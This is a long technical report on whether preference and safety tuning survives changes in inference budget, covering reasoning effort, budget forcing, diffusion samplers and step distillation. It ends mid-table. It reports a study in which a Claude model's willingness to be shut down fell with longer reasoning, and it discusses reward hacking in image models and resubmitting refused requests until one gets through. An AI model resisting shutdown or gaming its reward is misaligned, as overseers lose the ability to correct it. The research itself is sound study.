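# Does alignment trained at one inference budget hold at another?

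## What an inference budget is and how to tell whether alignment holds

The inference budget of an AI model is the computation it spends on one request. Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, is the behaviour developers train into a model so that people like its outputs and so that it declines dangerous requests. Developers train and test that behaviour at a particular budget, but whoever serves the model afterwards may choose a smaller one to save money and time, or a larger one to get better results. The training does not guarantee that the behaviour will hold at the new budget.

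A model's inference budget can change without users doing anything. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool Claude Code from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the interface seemed frozen. Its internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, though most of them stayed on the new default, and the company went back to high on April 7, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The change did not alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The complaints were about coding, not safety. Still, if tests of quality understated a drop that users noticed, a safety property that nobody re-tested at medium effort could shift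 unnoticed.

Defaults also change between model versions. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default, and Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium. The same level produces a different amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's documentation page for the setting, *Effort*, advises customers to rerun their own evaluations across the levels instead of carrying over an old setting.

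### Steps, tokens and answers

Most image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, and their budget is the number of sampling steps. To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean picture $z_0$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

The index $t$ marks the noise level, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains and $\sigma_t$ sets how much noise is added. A neural network receives the mixture and learns to estimate the clean picture, or equivalently the noise. To generate a new picture, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to move to a slightly lower noise level, and repeats until no noise is left. Rough structure appears first and detail later, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls coarse-to-fine refinement. A flow model instead learns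 a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move towards a finished one, and the sampler follows it. In both cases the sampler solves a differential equation numerically. The path from noise to picture is curved, so the sampler needs many steps to follow it closely, and with only a few long steps it ends up at a different point.

The size of the error depends on the sampler as well as the number of steps. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects results for a standard set of small images, scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. The sampler DDIM scores 4.16 with 100 steps and 6.84 with 20. DPM-Solver, a later sampler built for coarse steps, scores 2.87 with 20 runs of the network. The number of network runs can differ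 from the number of steps, because some samplers run the network more than once per step. Guidance, a common technique that pushes an image towards its text prompt, also needs two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. Two studies that both report "20 steps" may therefore have used quite different amounts of computation.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate work before it answers. Its reasoning budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is allowed to use, or actually uses, for that work. OpenAI lets customers cap the total tokens in a response, including reasoning, and a model that reaches the cap stops mid-response, sometimes before it has written any visible text. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer effort levels, which are less strict than a cap. OpenAI's range from none to max, though the available levels depend on the model, and Anthropic's range from low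 to max. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Lower effort also leads to fewer and shorter tool calls, and in long agent prompts the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at the low level.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which gives researchers tighter control over the length of a model's reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that normally ends it, sometimes with "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker whenever the model produces it and add "Wait", after which the model tends to keep reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a variant that keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning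 reaches an exact token count.

Lengthening works less well than its first results suggested. Muennighoff and colleagues appended "Wait" to force longer reasoning, which raised their model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gain flattened by the sixth "Wait", and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent scaling to the cap on length, because scores fall as the cap is lowered. Adding "Wait" sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and sometimes does nothing. This also complicates safety experiments that use budget forcing, since a reasoning trace that an experimenter stretched to 8,000 tokens is a different kind of text from one that reached that length without intervention.

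The remaining budget is the number of answers drawn. Generation usually involves chance, so repeating a request gives a different output. In best-of-n, a developer draws n answers and keeps the one that a reward model (a model that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgment) rates highest. In majority voting, the developer keeps the most common answer. Commercial products offer similar methods. Google describes Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for hard problems, as exploring several hypotheses in parallel, and OpenAI sells a pro mode that does more model work per answer and that customers set separately from effort. Users can also draw more answers by resubmitting a refused request until one attempt goes through. They end up with the most harmful of n answers, and judging a model by that answer is called worst-of-n.

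### What preference tuning optimises

Preference tuning starts from a model that can already answer questions or draw pictures. People compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a reward model to give preferred outputs higher scores, then adjust the original model so that its outputs score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this process for language models, along with methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

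The quantity that training maximises is expected reward minus β times KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ an output, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training (treated as a probability distribution over outputs) and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before tuning. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model trained on its score alone may exploit its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A smaller β lets the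 tuned model move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to get a higher reward.

The exact solution to this problem is a model that gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the untuned model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The optimal tuned model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the same objective to diffusion models in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, with rewards such as a predicted aesthetic score for images or the stability of a designed protein.

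Both terms of the objective are averages over outputs that the model produces during training, at whatever budget the developers chose. If a language model always finished its reasoning in training, its samples would almost never include a half-finished argument followed by a forced end marker. The reward model would therefore have scored almost no such outputs, and the KL penalty, which weights each output by how often $\pi$ produces it, would have barely constrained what the model writes after the marker. The tuned model may still refuse a harmful request from that position, but the refusal would have generalised from other positions.

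### The trained model and what users receive

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a method for tuning a model with its deployment procedure in mind, treats an inference procedure as a mapping T from one distribution over outputs to another. Training shapes the model's output distribution, π, but users receive outputs drawn from T(π). Drawing a single ordinary answer leaves the distribution unchanged, so T(π) = π, while best-of-n shifts probability towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Changing T therefore changes the model's behaviour even though its weights stay the same.

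The notation fits best-of-n exactly. It needs a small adjustment for diffusion models, because the weights define only a network that estimates noise, and the distribution over images also depends on the sampler and step count. We can let π be the distribution that infinitely fine sampling would give, and T the coarser sampling actually used. Budget forcing also needs an adjustment, because it edits the text during generation, so T has to act on the model's next-token probabilities and not just on its finished answers.

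T covers the choice of sampler as well as the size of the budget. Gao and colleagues report that one image model scores an FID of 2.32 with a deterministic sampler and 1.36 (lower is better) with a sampler that adds fresh noise at intermediate steps, using the same weights and 511 runs of the network in both cases. Changing T doesn't always hurt. Uehara and colleagues show that predicted aesthetic scores rise as a search over partly denoised images gets wider, with no fine-tuning.

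*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses expressing willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. Most of the models tested were stable across reasoning lengths on such safety questions, so this result is an exception, but it shows that a result at one length may not hold at another.

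Step distillation differs from lowering the step count, though people easily confuse the two. A developer who distils an image model trains a student to do in a few sampling steps what its teacher does in many. In progressive distillation, the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one, and the developer repeats this until only a handful remain. The student has new weights, so π has changed along with T, and if people like the student's pictures less, either change could be the cause. Some developers package the distilled skill as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged originals. This still counts as a change of weights, because the network that runs computes something new. Switching to a better sampler usually leaves the network unchanged.

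### Three tests of holding

"The alignment held" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

One meaning of "alignment holds" is that the tuned model gets the same absolute score at the new budget as at the training budget. Customers care about this score, and it is easy to measure. But it mixes the effect of tuning with the effects the budget has on any model. An image made in ten steps may look worse than one made in fifty even if the model was never tuned.

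Retained gain separates the two. It is the improvement over the untuned model at the new budget, divided by the improvement at the training budget:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_{\text{tuned}}(\text{new}) - S_{\text{untuned}}(\text{new})}{S_{\text{tuned}}(\text{training}) - S_{\text{untuned}}(\text{training})}$$

The scores in this table are invented.

| Case | Untuned, training budget | Tuned, training budget | Untuned, new budget | Tuned, new budget | Retained gain |
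|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, 50 steps cut to 10 | 20 | 26 | 15 | 21 | 100% |
| Another image model, same cut | 20 | 26 | 15 | 17 | 33% |
| Language model given longer reasoning | 60 | 72 | 71 | 73 | 17% |

In the top row, the tuned and untuned models both lose five points when sampling drops from fifty steps to ten. Tuning adds six points at either budget, so all of its gain survives and the loss comes from the coarser sampling. The tuned model's score alone would wrongly suggest that the alignment had partly failed. In the bottom row, the tuned model's score rises by a point, which looks stable, but longer reasoning raises the untuned model almost to the same level, so tuning then adds very little.

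Retained gain also has weaknesses. It requires running the untuned model at both budgets, which doubles the work. When the original gain is small, noise can change the ratio greatly. It also treats every point of reward as equal in value, which no reward model guarantees. Many studies instead report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tuned model's output to the untuned model's. If both models run at the same budget, a win rate is already a relative measure. A 50% win rate means no gain, so a fall from 70% to 60% means that half the gain was retained.

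Judging refusals requires both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A test of safety training should therefore check whether the balance between the two rates stays the same across budgets. If a smaller reasoning budget cuts attack success from 20% to 10% but raises over-refusal from 5% to 30%, the model has become more reluctant overall, but these figures don't show that it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It has become worse at telling them apart if both rates rise, and better if both fall. With only 200 requests and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a three-point difference between two budgets could easily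 be chance.

### Liked pictures and refused requests

These tests apply to two kinds of measurement. A preference score records whether people like an output, or whether a reward model trained on their judgments rates it highly. A safety measure records whether the model did something harmful, such as complying with a request it should have refused. Most of the evidence on image models consists of preference scores, which show whether a picture still looks attractive and matches its prompt after the sampler or step count changes. A plain diffusion model can't refuse in words, so a safety test for it would have to count harmful pictures.

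Changes in preference scores and attack success rates need to be interpreted differently. A preference score is an average of graded judgments, and it can fall by two points without any viewer noticing. A two-point rise in attack success means two more harmful answers for every hundred harmful requests. An average can also hold steady while rare outputs get much worse, and persistent attackers look for those rare outputs. If a tuned image model keeps its whole aesthetic gain at ten steps, that is good evidence about aesthetic tuning but only weak evidence about whether a language model will keep refusing when its reasoning is cut short.

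## Changing the sampler or step count of a preference-tuned image model

Developers can change an image model's sampler without changing the model's weights. They can vary the number of steps and whether the sampler adds fresh random noise at each one. Developers who tune image models by reinforcement learning often train with a few noisy steps, because training requires generating many images, and then deploy with many noise-free steps. Most of the gain from tuning remains after that switch. There is less evidence on whether it remains when developers cut the steps of a finished model, which would save money at deployment.

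### Samplers with and without added noise

A deterministic sampler follows the velocity that the network predicts and nothing else, so the starting noise fixes the finished picture. Its path solves an ordinary differential equation, hence the name ODE sampling. A stochastic sampler adds a little new noise at every step and removes correspondingly more. Its path solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

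$$dz_t = \Big(v(z_t,t) - \tfrac{g_t^2}{2}\, s(z_t,t)\Big)\,dt + g_t\, dw$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture), $v$ is the velocity, $dw$ is the new noise and $g_t$ sets its strength. The score $s$ is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy pictures at level $t$, and it points from a noisy picture towards more probable ones. Flow models have no separate network for the score, so the sampler calculates it from the velocity as $s = -(z_t + (1-t)v)/t$.

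Setting $g_t = 0$ gives back the deterministic sampler. With $g_t$ above zero, the new noise spreads the pictures out and the score term pulls them back towards where pictures are common. Together these two terms change the density $p_t$ at a rate of

$$\frac{g_t^2}{2}\,\nabla\cdot\big(\nabla p_t - s\,p_t\big)$$

This is zero when $s = \nabla \log p_t$, because then $s\,p_t = \nabla p_t$. The network is trained to estimate the score $\nabla \log p_t$ during pretraining. In theory, every noise strength therefore gives the same distribution of finished pictures, although the same starting noise can lead to different pictures.

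The theory assumes exact scores and infinitely small steps. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, work out what happens with large steps in the simplest possible case, a model that has only one picture to produce and predicts it perfectly. The usual stochastic sampler calculates the velocity and score once, at the start of a step, and ignores the effect of the noise it then adds. A step of length $\Delta t$ should bring the noise level down from $t$ to $t' = t - \Delta t$. It actually leaves

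$$\sqrt{\Big(t' - \frac{g_t^2\,\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2 + g_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

which is always more than $t'$. Take equally spaced steps and $g_t = 0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, a common setting. A step that should end at noise level 0.40 ends at about 0.401 if the sampler takes 40 steps in all, at 0.415 if it takes ten, and at 0.473 if it takes five. The network's next input is then noisier than its label, which makes the next estimate worse. Stochastic and deterministic sampling can therefore score differently before anyone has tuned the model.

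### Training on ten steps and deploying on forty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, tuned the open image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten stochastic sampling steps and evaluated it with 40, the model's default. Their method adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from language models. For each prompt the model generates a group of 24 pictures, and a reward model or a fixed rule scores them. Each picture then gets an advantage, its score relative to the rest of its group:

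$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{24})}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{24})}$$

Training makes the sampling steps that produced above-average images more probable and those that produced below-average images less probable. It also applies the usual KL penalty.

The algorithm must compute a step's probability in order to raise it. This is easy with a stochastic sampler, because each step is drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose centre comes from the network and whose width the developer fixes. A deterministic step has no such distribution, so getting a usable probability takes a lot of computation. Noise also helps the model explore. Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $g_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and found that rewards rose slowly at $a = 0.1$ and faster at 0.7, with no further benefit at 1.0. Much higher noise ruined the images, so the reward dropped to zero and training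 failed.

They tuned separate models for three tasks. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. The text-rendering task compares the words on a drawn sign with those in the prompt. PickScore is a reward model trained on human choices between pictures, so it is the only one of the three rewards that measures preference in the ordinary sense. With 40 steps, GenEval accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95, text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31.

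These are large gains at a budget not used during tuning. Calculating retained gains would also require the tuned and untuned scores with ten stochastic steps, but Liu and colleagues give only the 40-step scores. They also compared models tuned with 40 steps to models tuned with ten. Tuning with ten steps was more than four times as fast on all three tasks and reached the same final reward. If the mismatch between training and deployment had lowered the reward much, the models tuned with the full 40 steps should have scored higher. Tuning with five steps gave no consistent further speed-up and sometimes slowed training. They ran this comparison without the KL penalty.

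A ten-step sampler runs the network at ten noise levels and a 40-step sampler runs it at 40, so at least 30 of the 40 were not used in tuning. The result therefore also implies that the change tuning made at ten levels carried over to the levels in between.

Liu and colleagues compared samples from the untuned model and could see no difference between 40 deterministic and 40 stochastic steps, but with ten stochastic steps colours drifted and fine detail blurred. Training on ten-step samples still works because the advantage depends only on how pictures compare within a group. For example, four pictures for the same prompt might score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 with fine sampling, and 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with coarse sampling. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases. Subtracting the group mean removes any penalty shared equally by all the pictures, and dividing by the standard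 deviation removes any uniform shrinking of the gaps between their scores.

This protection would fail if ten steps blurred small lettering more than large lettering, because pictures with large letters would win their groups and the model would learn to draw large letters that users with 40 steps don't need. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) also reports that Flow-GRPO's stochastic sampler produces noisy pictures, which reward models trained on clean pictures score less reliably, and proposes a cleaner sampler for training. Flow-GRPO's results suggest that the rankings at ten steps were still good enough for training on these three tasks.

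### What the KL penalty protects

Removing the KL penalty hardly changed scores on the tuned tasks, but it made the model worse in other ways. Liu and colleagues checked for this with a separate set of prompts and several scorers, including DeQA, which rates visible distortion, and ImageReward, a reward model for general human preference.

| Tuned for | KL penalty | Score on that task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
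|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

(The untuned row lists the three task scores in the order GenEval, text, PickScore.)

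Without the penalty, the GenEval model still put the right objects in the right places, but its pictures were much more distorted and its ImageReward score fell to half the untuned model's. The PickScore model kept its picture quality but lost variety, producing nearly the same picture from different starting noise. Liu and colleagues treat both failures as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways nobody wanted. The scores all come from 40-step sampling, so the change of sampler may have added to the damage.

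The penalty should help when the sampler changes. In Flow-GRPO, it is the squared difference between the tuned and original models' velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the noise level and step length. Every sampler for a flow model uses those velocities, so keeping the tuned model's velocities close to the original's limits how far its images can move from the original model's under any sampler, including ones that training didn't use.

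### Why tuning can make samplers disagree

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, directly studied the switch from stochastic training to deterministic deployment. With an ideal pretrained model, all samplers produce the same distribution of pictures because the network supplies the true score at every noise level. In preference tuning, the reward applies only to the finished picture, as does the KL penalty in the objective the paper analyses. Many sets of intermediate scores can lead a stochastic sampler to the same finished pictures, and the objective does not favour the set that matches the intermediate densities. Once the network's score $s$ differs from the true score $\nabla \log p_t$, the added noise and the score correction no longer cancel, so changing the noise strength changes the pictures.

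They call the resulting difference the reward gap. Let $\eta$ be the noise strength used in tuning, where 0 is deterministic and 1 is the standard amount for a diffusion model. Take the weights tuned at $\eta$, generate finished pictures $Y^{\mathrm{SDE}}$ with that same noise and $Y^{\mathrm{ODE}}$ with none, and compare the average rewards:

$$\Delta_\eta = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(Y^{\mathrm{ODE}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(Y^{\mathrm{SDE}})\big]\Big|$$

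On this scale, Flow-GRPO's setting of 0.7 works out at an $\eta$ of about 0.5.

Their simplest example replaces pictures with single numbers. The data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noising process adds noise up to a maximum level $T$. The reward is $r(x) = -(x-1)^2$, which is highest when a sample lands on 1. Tuning can only add a constant shift inside the score. A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the samples back, so the best stochastic model has a mean of $1/(1+\beta/2)$ instead of 1. Running the same tuned model without noise gives a slightly smaller mean, and Sheng and colleagues prove that

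$$\Delta_\eta \le \frac{1}{2T} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

where the last term becomes negligible as $T$ grows. With $T = 10$, $\beta = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, their formulas give a mean of 0.50 with noise and 0.455 without. The average rewards are −1.250 and −1.287, so the gap is 0.037, against a leading bound of 0.05. Tuning raised the stochastic reward by 0.75, which makes the gap about a twentieth of the gain. For a second type of noising process, which shrinks the data as it adds noise, the bound falls exponentially in $T^2$.

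Real networks don't reduce to one shift, so they also prove a general bound:

$$\Delta_\eta \le L_r\, C\, \max\{\eta, \eta^2\}\,\sqrt{1+A}$$

The bound requires three assumptions: a small change in a noisy picture changes the network's score by at most a fixed multiple $L$ of that change, the average squared size of the score stays below $A$, and the reward changes by at most $L_r$ times the change in the picture. $C$ depends on $L$ and the noise schedule. Under these assumptions, the gap grows at most quadratically with the noise used in training.

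The bound describes how the gap scales but gives no usable number for a particular model. In the proof, $C$ grows exponentially with $L$, and Sheng and colleagues don't estimate $L$ or $A$ for the models they test. GenEval's reward also breaks the smoothness assumption, since moving an object by one pixel can flip the detector's output. The bound covers only a change in noise. Changing the step count adds a further error, which shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller.

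### How much reward the deterministic sampler keeps

Sheng and colleagues tested the gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model. They tuned it with DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method that also treats each sampling step as an action. They kept the sampler at 50 steps throughout, so their results isolate the effect of the noise. The table gives scores after 200 training updates. The untuned model scored 0.32 on ImageReward and 20.69 on PickScore. The last column is this report's calculation from their scores, using the untuned model's score as the baseline for both samplers.

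| Tuned and scored on | Training noise η | Deterministic | Stochastic | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 87% |
| ImageReward | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 85% |
| ImageReward | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 76% |
| PickScore | 1.0 | 21.11 | 21.28 | 71% |
| PickScore | 1.2 | 21.17 | 21.33 | 75% |
| PickScore | 1.5 | 21.10 | 21.36 | 61% |

On these figures, switching off the noise removes between an eighth and two fifths of the gain, with the largest loss at the highest noise. But these fractions are not proper retained gains, because the two samplers' scores already differed before tuning. On the same kind of animal prompts, Sheng and colleagues report an untuned ImageReward score of 0.38 without noise and 0.54 with it. After 200 updates at $\eta = 1.2$, the scores were 0.92 and 1.03. Tuning added 0.54 under deterministic sampling and 0.49 under stochastic sampling,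 a retained gain of about 110%. With longer and more varied prompts, the gains were 0.74 and 0.70, or about 106%.

So the apparent 15% loss at $\eta = 1.2$ existed before tuning. The excess over 100% is probably noise. Individual ImageReward scores have a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.8, so if each average used one picture for each of the 398 animal prompts, its standard error would be about 0.04, too large to distinguish a gain of 0.54 from one of 0.49.

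The result is slightly less favourable on PickScore. In a longer run at $\eta = 1.2$, the stochastic sampler scored 0.115 higher than the deterministic one before tuning and 0.146 higher after 200 updates, so the deterministic sampler had gained about 0.03 less, out of a total gain of roughly half a point. The gap reached 0.178 at 800 updates and fell to 0.090 by 1,400.

The run then collapsed. At update 1,476, the PickScore gap between the two samplers jumped to 0.907, and the ImageReward gap jumped from 0.020 to 0.564. Until then, results from one sampler had been a fair guide to results from the other. Developers could check for this by scoring a few images from both samplers during training, which would take little compute, but one collapse isn't enough to tell whether the gap widens early enough to serve as a warning.

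The gap can also reverse. Sheng and colleagues tuned FLUX.1, a newer flow model, with MixGRPO, which adds noise during only part of the sampling path and samples the rest deterministically. The gap shrank towards zero, and at $\eta = 1.2$ the deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed one. Other methods bring training even closer to deployment. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, describes one that adds noise at a single randomly chosen step and samples all the others deterministically.

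### Tuning without reference to the sampler

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removes the sampler from the training objective. The method generates a group of pictures with any sampler, scores them and calculates advantages as Flow-GRPO does. It then discards the sampling path, mixes each finished picture with fresh noise at randomly chosen levels, and trains the network to predict the velocity, as in pretraining. The advantage multiplies the loss, so the network moves towards the correct velocity for a good picture and away from it for a bad one. Since training no longer needs the probability of a sampling step, it doesn't need a stochastic sampler.

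The method reached 0.985 on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and matched Flow-GRPO's 0.95 in about a sixteenth of the GPU time. Xue and colleagues also compared deterministic and stochastic sampling under the same training set-up, using text rendering and ImageReward as rewards. They report "highly similar reward performance across different numbers of steps". The curves behind that statement plot reward against GPU hours of training. They show that either sampler works for tuning, but not how one finished model performs when sampled at 10, 20 and 40 steps, which is the test that would settle the question about deployment.

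A proof by Xue and colleagues may also help explain why Sheng and colleagues found such small gaps. It shows that, if we ignore the error from finite steps, a single DDPO update points in the same direction at each noise level as an update on Xue and colleagues' advantage-weighted pretraining loss. If the pretrained model is perfect, a small update in that direction moves its scores towards the true scores of a distribution with slightly higher average reward, and different samplers given true scores produce the same distribution, apart from finite-step error. So DDPO pushes the intermediate scores in a consistent direction even though the reward applies only to the finished picture. Over hundreds of updates, an imperfect network can still drift away from that direction.

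### One tuned model at different step counts

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of step count. Zhang and Liu sampled the public Flow-GRPO model tuned for GenEval with 25 deterministic steps, generating 32 images for each of the benchmark's 553 prompts. Under the official scoring rule, the untuned model scored 0.64 and the tuned model 0.94, compared with published scores of 0.63 and 0.95 at 40 steps. The gain at 25 steps is about 94% of the gain at 40, but because the published scores are rounded, it could be anywhere from 88% to 100%.

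An average like this could hide a skill that depends on the extra steps. Zhang and Liu give an official-rule score for spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", which were the untuned model's weakest skill. The score rose from 0.23 to 0.96 with 25 steps, which is 97% of the gain Liu and colleagues had reported with 40 steps (0.24 to 0.99). The untuned model couldn't match this by luck, because even with 128 attempts at a relation prompt, it succeeded less often than the tuned model did with one.

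Zhang and Liu also ran the version tuned without a KL penalty. Under a stricter rule that requires the exact number of objects, the untuned model scored 0.51, the ordinary tuned model 0.91 and the version without the penalty 0.92. The side effects persisted at 25 steps. Asked for a purple bear, the untuned and ordinary tuned models drew a toy, which the detector rejected. The version without the penalty drew a bear that the detector accepted, but in the same pale style whatever the starting noise.

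Both 25 and 40 steps are more than the ten that Liu and colleagues used in training. These results therefore support tuning a model with fewer steps and deploying it with more. They provide much weaker evidence about tuning at 40 steps and deploying at eight, where coarse sampling causes larger errors that the weights have not been adapted to.

Adding sampling steps can also shrink the gain from tuning, depending on what the tuning changed. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) leaves the image model unchanged and trains a small policy to choose better starting noise. The policy was tested at a range of step counts, including some not used in training. Its advantage over random noise on two preference scores, PickScore and HPSv2, was largest with few steps and narrowed as steps were added. The paper's explanation is that starting noise strongly influences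 a picture made in a few steps, and a longer denoising process gradually reduces that influence. On the aesthetic score, however, one version of the policy kept a substantial lead at every step count. For models already compressed to a few steps, *FewStepRL* (2026) reports that the benefit of adding steps after reward tuning "saturates quickly".

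## Compressing a preference-tuned image model into a few steps

Four sampling steps are far too few for an ordinary image model, whether or not it has been preference-tuned. *FewStepRL* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 9.96 with 32 steps and −4.49 with four on HPSv3, a reward model for human preference. Developers who need four-step generation therefore use step distillation, which changes the model's weights as well as the step count. They can preference-tune the model before, during or after distillation. Tuning works well on distilled models, and most of them barely change when run with more steps than in training. It is much less clear how much of the gain survives when tuning comes before distillation, because Stability AI's experiment with that order omitted the comparison needed to measure this.

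### How a student learns to take long steps

An ordinary flow model predicts an instantaneous velocity $v(z_t,t)$, which is right only at the noisy picture $z_t$ itself. Many distilled models instead predict the average velocity over the whole stretch from noise level $t$ down to a lower level $r$:

$$u(z_t,t,r)=\frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(z_\nu,\nu)\,d\nu$$

One subtraction then covers the distance: $z_r = z_t-(t-r)\,u(z_t,t,r)$.

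Suppose each finished picture is a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An exact sampler that starts from the noise value 2 passes through 1.41 at the halfway level and ends at 2. The instantaneous velocity at the start is 2, so a single full-length step gives 2 − 2 = 0. Every other starting value also gives 0, which is like producing the same blurry average picture each time. The average velocity over the path from 2 is 0, so a single step using it ends at 2, matching the exact sampler.

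Trajectory matching trains the student to land where the teacher's path lands. The repeated halving of steps in progressive distillation usually takes five or more rounds, and the errors accumulate, according to Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024), in *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*. Consistency distillation trains the student to jump from any point on a path straight to its end. MeanFlow uses a relation between the two velocities,

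$$v(z_t,t)=u(z_t,t,r)+(t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

where $du/dt$ is the rate at which the average velocity changes along the path. With this relation, a developer can train the student's average velocity from the teacher's instantaneous velocity without running the teacher's sampler.

Distribution matching trains the student to produce the same distribution of pictures as the teacher, by any path. The student generates a picture, and the developer adds noise to it. The frozen teacher and an auxiliary network then each estimate the velocity at that noisy picture. The auxiliary network is continually trained on the student's output, so its estimate reflects the student's distribution, while the teacher's estimate reflects the teacher's. The difference between the estimates shows how the student's pictures should change to become more typical of the teacher, and it vanishes when the distributions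 match. This procedure strongly penalises pictures the teacher would rarely make, but only weakly penalises leaving out pictures the teacher would make. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried distribution matching alone in *Flash-DMD*, and their student's pictures soon developed unnaturally high contrast and lost fine texture. They added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and trained the student to make pictures that the discriminator would classify as real.

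A student may therefore learn from real photographs as well as from its teacher, and its preference scores can change a lot without any preference tuning. SDXL, the teacher in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, scores 0.71 on ImageReward. Their four-step student reached 0.97 before they used any reward model, while an older four-step student made from SDXL by consistency distillation scores 0.56. To measure what preference tuning contributes, a developer needs to compare the tuned student with an untuned one distilled in the same way, because comparing it with the teacher mixes the effects of tuning and distillation.

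### Do the student and the teacher agree on particular pictures?

Two models can have similar average scores and still respond differently to the same starting noise. Kim and Lee (2026) measured this in *ProxySearch* for several released students and their teachers. For each of 100 prompts, they gave the student and its teacher the same 32 starting noises, scored the pictures, and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The teachers ran with 50 steps (FLUX) and 28 steps (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large).

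| Score used for ranking | FLUX student, 1 step | FLUX student, 4 steps | SD 3.5 student, 1 step | SD 3.5 student, 4 steps |
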